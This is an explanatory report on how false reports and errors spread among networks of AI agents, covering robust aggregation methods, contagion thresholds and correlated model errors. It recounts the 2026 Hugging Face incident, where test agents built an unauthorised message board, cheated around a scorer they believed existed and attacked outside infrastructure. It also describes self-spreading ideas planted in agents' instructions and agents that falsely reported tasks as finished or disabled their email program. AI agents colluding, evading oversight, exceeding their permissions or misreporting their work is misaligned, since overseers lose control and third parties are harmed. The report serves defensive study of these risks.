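Filtering messages can't undo a harmful action. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) notes that attacks through actions are hard to resist when agents don't know each other's policies. In a warehouse, for example, software can discard a robot's false report that an aisle is clear, but stopping the robot from blocking the aisle requires a physical safeguard.

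### Filtering numerical reports

Filters such as the trimmed mean can help when the harm comes through messages. An agent sorts the reports, drops the *f* highest and the *f* lowest, and averages the rest. It needs at least 2*f* + 1 reports, of which no more than *f* are false.

Every report that remains then lies within the range of the honest ones. If a remaining report were higher than every honest report, the *f* reports dropped above it would also be false. That would make *f* + 1 false reports, one more than the assumption allows. The same argument works at the lower end. How well the trimmed mean limits a liar's influence therefore depends on how closely the honest agents agree. A liar can do little harm if their estimates run from 4 to 6 minutes, but the guarantee is of little use if the range is 4 to 60.

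The median, or middle report, is the trimmed mean with the most reports removed. In the first example it is 5. But agents that learn together usually share long lists of numbers, and taking the median of each position separately can give a result that no agent proposed. If three agents recommend three different routes as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the combined result is (0, 0, 0), which selects no route.

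The medoid, the report with the smallest total distance to all the others, avoids this problem because it is always a report that some agent sent. It needs a majority of agents to be honest and to send reports that lie close together. Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, point out that if all the reports are far apart, the medoid will be far from the centre too. They also tested a soft medoid, a weighted average that favours reports close to the others. In their simulations, agents using it earned more total reward than agents using the mean, the median or the medoid. Each agent worked in its own environment, though, so a bad agent could harm the others only through the numbers it shared.

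### Choosing among written answers

Embedding models turn text into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Trimming each position separately makes little sense here, because a single number in the list has no clear meaning of its own. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, propose a method called SecMAS that compares whole answers. A manager agent gives the same subtask to *m* agents, of which it assumes at most *f* are bad, and then proceeds as follows:

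1. It turns every answer into an embedding and measures the similarity of each pair.
2. For each answer, it adds up the *m* − *f* − 2 highest similarities to other answers.
3. It uses the answer with the highest total.

With ten agents and *f* = 2, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to its six closest neighbours. Suppose the two bad agents send identical false answers, which have a similarity of 1. Any two honest answers have a similarity of 0.9, and a false and an honest answer have a similarity of 0.4. An honest answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A false answer matches only one other false answer, so it scores 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.0 and loses.

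The method depends on the honest agents giving similar answers. If honest answers have a similarity of only 0.5 to each other, and the false answers are vague compromises with a similarity of 0.6 to each honest one, a false answer scores 4.0 and an honest one 3.2. Agreement among the honest agents matters more when there are more bad agents. With four bad agents out of ten, *f* = 4 and the original similarities, the honest answers win 3.6 to 3.4. If the similarity between honest answers falls from 0.9 to 0.8, they lose 3.2 to 3.4.

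Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, with two bad agents in a group of ten. Other ways of combining answers, such as having the manager summarise them, failed in up to 100 per cent of tasks under the strongest attack. With SecMAS, almost no attacks succeeded, even when the attacker knew the method. SecMAS also resisted three bad agents, but it became vulnerable when the manager assumed one bad agent and there were two. Assuming too many bad agents did little harm to the quality of the answers, so Wang and colleagues suggest assuming that just under half the group may be bad.

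The choice of tasks favoured the method. A language model wrote each task and its solution, and the researchers kept only the tasks whose solutions a second model confirmed. Honest agents are more likely to give similar answers to such tasks than to questions on which experts disagree. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may fail when the quality of honest answers varies a lot. The method also relies on an honest manager. Running ten agents costs about ten times as much as running one.

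### Resisting liars without ignoring dissenters

An agent that receives reports over a long period can also learn whom to trust. Anthropic tested this with four scripted scouts that told a Claude agent about conditions it couldn't see, such as the speed of different routes. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, and nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report.

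As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the routing decisions fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models but stayed near 0.85 for Mythos 5. Anthropic compared the models with two rules: trusting every scout, and excluding a scout as soon as two others contradict it. Newer models generally came closer to the second rule. The test favours the listener, because three of the four sources are honest and it can check their reports against each other, which it couldn't do if the liar were the only source for a fact.

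Methods that filter out a faulty agent's report can also discard a true report from an honest agent that is the only source for a fact. Suppose the reports of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 100 are temperatures from different corners of a cold warehouse, and the fifth agent is standing next to a fire. The trimmed mean of 5.33 leaves out the only reading that shows the fire. SecMAS would also pass over a lone correct answer, because it relies on agreement. In Anthropic's hidden-profile task, a group can find the right answer only if it listens to members who know something the others don't. Anthropic notes that simply making agents more or less sceptical would improve either their resistance to bad reports or their use of information that others lack, and worsen the other.

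A group can avoid this choice if it can check an unusual report before accepting or discarding it. If the group loses 2 points by sending a robot to look for the fire and 100 by ignoring a real fire, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fire is above 2 per cent. A liar can waste the group's effort with false alarms, but each one gives the others reason to think its next alarm is less likely to be real, until they can safely ignore the liar. This works only if the agents remember who raised each alarm and the liar cannot return under a new name.

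## How errors spread and coincide across a network of agents

Trimmed means and other filters for false reports assume that only a minority of the reports are wrong. An error can become the majority view when one agent spreads it to others through messages or shared files, or when agents that run on the same model make the same mistake without any contact. Cutting the links between agents stops the spread, but agents that share a model can still make the same mistake.

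### When an error keeps growing

Suppose an agent that has picked up an error meets *k* unaffected agents, and each of them adopts the error with probability *p*. On average, the agent passes it on to

$$R = pk$$

others. If they all do the same, the error reaches another $R^2$ agents in the next step, $R^3$ in the one after, and so on. It keeps growing while *R* is above 1, so each affected agent must meet more than 1/*p* others. If *R* is below 1, the error dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − *R*) agents, including the first.

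If *p* = 0.5 and each agent tries to pass an error to one other, the error reaches two agents on average. If each tries to pass it to three others, *R* is 1.5, and the error reaches an average of about 170 agents in ten steps. About 24 per cent of these errors still die out by chance, often because the first agent convinces none of its three contacts. Growth also slows once most agents have already encountered the error.

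*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested how large *p* can get for ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on. In one experiment, agents met in pairs and lost all memory of the conversation afterwards, so an idea could survive only in their files. Agents that had saved the idea among their standing instructions converted the next agent in 55 per cent of meetings, compared with 17 per cent for agents that had saved it in another file. By the threshold rule, the idea would need at least two contacts per agent to keep growing in the first case and six in the second.

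An automated search selected these messages for their ability to spread, so ordinary errors probably spread less easily. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely. But more capable models were not always more resistant, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When the agents communicated through posts on a simulated social network, the search found no message that could spread by persuasion alone.

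The most effective defence was a short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's standing instructions, which made agents almost immune even when the researchers searched again for messages that would get past it. Warned agents often persuaded affected ones to delete the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited". They looked for successful cases on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any had spread widely.

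An idea can change as it spreads. In some chains, agents kept passing on a message at the same rate while its original content faded. For example, a call for AI rights turned into a general promise to treat the next agent as real. An operator who searches for the original wording could miss later versions.

### Agents with many connections

The average number of connections can be misleading about the threshold. Suppose 90 agents in a network have 2 connections each and 10 hubs have 20 each, so the average is 3.8. If an error crosses a connection with probability 0.17, the average gives an estimate of about 0.65 for *R*, which implies that the error will die out.

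However, the ten hubs account for 200 of the 380 connection ends. If the connections are random, an error that crosses one of them reaches a hub more than half the time, and the hub can pass it on through 19 others. The agent that receives the error therefore has about 10.5 other connections on average, so *R* is about 1.8 and the number of affected agents grows. If the operator made only the ten hubs immune, *R* would fall to about 0.08. Protecting the hubs is even more important when operators spend too little on protection.

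An agent that connects two parts of a network can also stop an error from spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues planted an idea in one of six agents, then had all six work on a shared software project. In one layout, the agent with the planted idea could message all the others. In the second, it could message only one, which could then message the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the idea in the second layout, because it usually stopped at the agent in between.

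### The same mistake without contact

Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the group follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086,$$

or about 0.9 per cent. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, just like a single agent. Partial overlap is enough to do damage. If the five give identical answers in a fifth of cases and independent ones in the rest, the majority is wrong about 2.7 per cent of the time. Adding more copies of the same model can't bring this below 2 per cent.

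Shared errors also make agreement less informative. If five agents are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 59,000 times. If their errors are identical, they always agree, and their answer is wrong one time in ten. When the agents share a mistake, a method that favours the answer closest to the others, such as SecMAS, would choose it.

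Anthropic observed many near-identical choices among Claude agents. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each member of a group to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems, although they could have talked to each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all stopped cooperating at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards.

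These examples suggest that 30 copies of a model with the same instructions provide far fewer than 30 independent opinions. However, they don't measure how often agents make the same error, and most of the choices were harmless in themselves. Anthropic expects more variety among agents in the outside world, which have different histories and come from different companies, but still less than among people.

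Agents can also go wrong together because they share an environment. Anderson points out that many agents may work in the same code repository or read the same popular website. Anything there that misleads one agent can mislead all the others, even if they never exchange a message.

### The Hugging Face incident

Both mechanisms played a part in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026) and METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026) both published accounts of the incident on 26 August. METR is an independent evaluator of AI models, and its investigators worked at OpenAI for six days.

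OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw, but many of these tasks were accidentally impossible. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for others and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

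Many agents had already found the answers they needed, but not by the intended route. They believed a scorer would read the records of their work and reject such answers, so they looked for information about the scorer on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's scorer never made this check, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

METR used AI agents to classify the reasons 100 of the attackers gave for joining during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons.

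| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, but they found strong evidence that agents often knew they were going beyond their task. One agent acknowledged this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

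About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, so some of their similar behaviour may have arisen independently. For example, two agents apparently came up with the idea of personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Other agents later copied it, so the same habit can both arise independently and spread. The false belief about the scorer probably did both too. Agents found support for it in the same research paper, then confirmed it to each other.

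The board also had hubs. While one coordinator was active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Early on 12 July, many agents, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at once for unknown reasons. The attack then wound down. This is weak evidence that hubs matter, because many ordinary agents also stopped and the attack had produced little that the remaining agents could use.

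### Did the group make its members worse?

The message board may have made agents behave worse than they would have alone, or it may have brought together agents that were already misbehaving. Anderson argues that the group seems to have made its members' failures worse, but adds that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI's figures support this second point. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a previously solved one. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, so its agents probably had these habits before the test began.

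But gathering can't explain why agents that were already on the board joined the attack. METR counted 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them took part. Participation climbed rapidly from about 20 per cent after one agent reported a first success. Even so, the agents may have spread only the news of an opportunity, which each might have taken alone if it had known about it.

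Individual exchanges are better evidence of influence. OpenAI describes an agent that held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover doing so. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but decided to go ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

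Agents sometimes restrained each other too. When one agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea and the first dropped it. Some agents refused to take part in the attack. But such restraint was rare. In its search, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

Most plausibly, gathering explains which agents were on the board, and influence explains some of what they did there. To measure the effect of influence, OpenAI would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a board. Even without influence, gathering would have made the agents more dangerous because they pooled their discoveries. METR judged that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time.

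These agents also worked without many of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The incident therefore doesn't show how often agents in everyday use would do the same.

A weakness in METR's analysis is itself an example of the problem. The investigators had too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. It often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its account did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

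### What disaster research adds

*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the agents to people in a disaster. When their usual means of communication fail, people gather on whatever channel remains and improvise rules for using it. Simon finds the same pattern in another 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to a nearly abandoned programming wiki under more than 3,700 names.

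On this reading, the agents built the board partly because they had similar problems and no approved way to discuss them. Simon accepts that similar instructions or shared training could also explain the pattern. Either way, deleting the board isn't enough. OpenAI had unknowingly wiped an earlier one when it repaired the affected system in early July, and agents built another within days of the restart.

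Simon also argues that a group can coordinate well while its beliefs are false and its actions unauthorised. At least 19 agents adopted digital signatures so that others could check who had sent a message, but signatures couldn't correct the mistake about the scorer. Agreement grew as more agents repeated the claim without adding evidence for it. As in the voting example, a thousand agents that rely on the same paper provide no more evidence than one.

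### A small live laboratory

The Hugging Face incident involved agents with similar tasks on a single company's systems. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents in a setting closer to everyday use. In February 2026, they ran six agents with email accounts, chat access, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Four of the agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, and many tried to make them fail.

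The 11 case studies include agents that passed unsafe practices and defamatory claims on to others. In another case, a researcher who wasn't an agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program. Agents also sometimes reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. In a larger network, other agents could build on such a false report.

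The study was designed to show that failures can happen, which takes only one example, and not to measure how often they do. It had only six agents, so an error could reach at most five others, and the study can't show whether errors would keep spreading in a larger network. The researchers also let several people use the same agent, which the makers of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, warn against. An operator who followed this advice might see fewer failures.

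### Limiting errors and what it costs

Warnings make each agent less likely to adopt an error. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, a 2026 study of false memories that spread among agents, proposes a similar defence. Each agent first settles on an answer from its own knowledge, then examines the group's claims critically and justifies any change to its answer. But an agent that applies this defence too strictly may ignore the one agent that knows the decisive fact, as happens in hidden-profile tasks.

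Removing shared channels reduces the number of agents that an error can reach, but it also slows corrections. If each agent passes a correction on to ten new agents, it can reach 1,000 agents in three steps. If each passes it on to only two, reaching that many takes nine. How much the work suffers depends on how closely the agents' tasks are connected. Working separately did little harm in Anthropic's search for security flaws, but a great deal in the shared-code experiments by Mediratta and colleagues.

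Using different models can limit both mechanisms. An error with an *R* of 1.5 stops growing if at least a third of the agents are immune to it, and agents running on some models may be. In a vote among five agents, even weaker models can help. If three agents are right 90 per cent of the time and two are right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in about 2 per cent of cases, provided that their errors are independent, compared with 10 per cent for five identical agents. But if the three better agents run on the same model and make identical errors, they outvote the other two, and the majority is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. Models from different companies may also share some errors because they learn from much of the same text.

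Agents that run on different models may have to explain more to each other. METR noticed that agents on the board often understood very cryptic messages at once, perhaps because most of them ran on the same model. Such similarity is a disadvantage between a monitor and the agents it watches. Anderson recommends that the monitor always use a different model, ideally one from a different family.

Isolating affected agents works best early. With an *R* of 1.5, an operator that acts after five steps has to isolate about 21 agents, while one that waits ten steps has to isolate about 170. OpenAI missed several chances to act early. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI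 now expects staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Fast isolation also stops healthy agents. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of 1,000 agents daily, ten agents a day lose their work or wait for a check. If one of the ten is a coordinator, the agents that depend on it wait too. In August 2026, OpenAI reported significant costs and delays from its response to the incident, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

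Isolating one agent doesn't help if its replacement would make the same mistake. OpenAI therefore withdrew the main model. It is also training other models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. Anderson warns that agents trained to resist manipulation may hold on to their own goals too firmly and become harder to correct.
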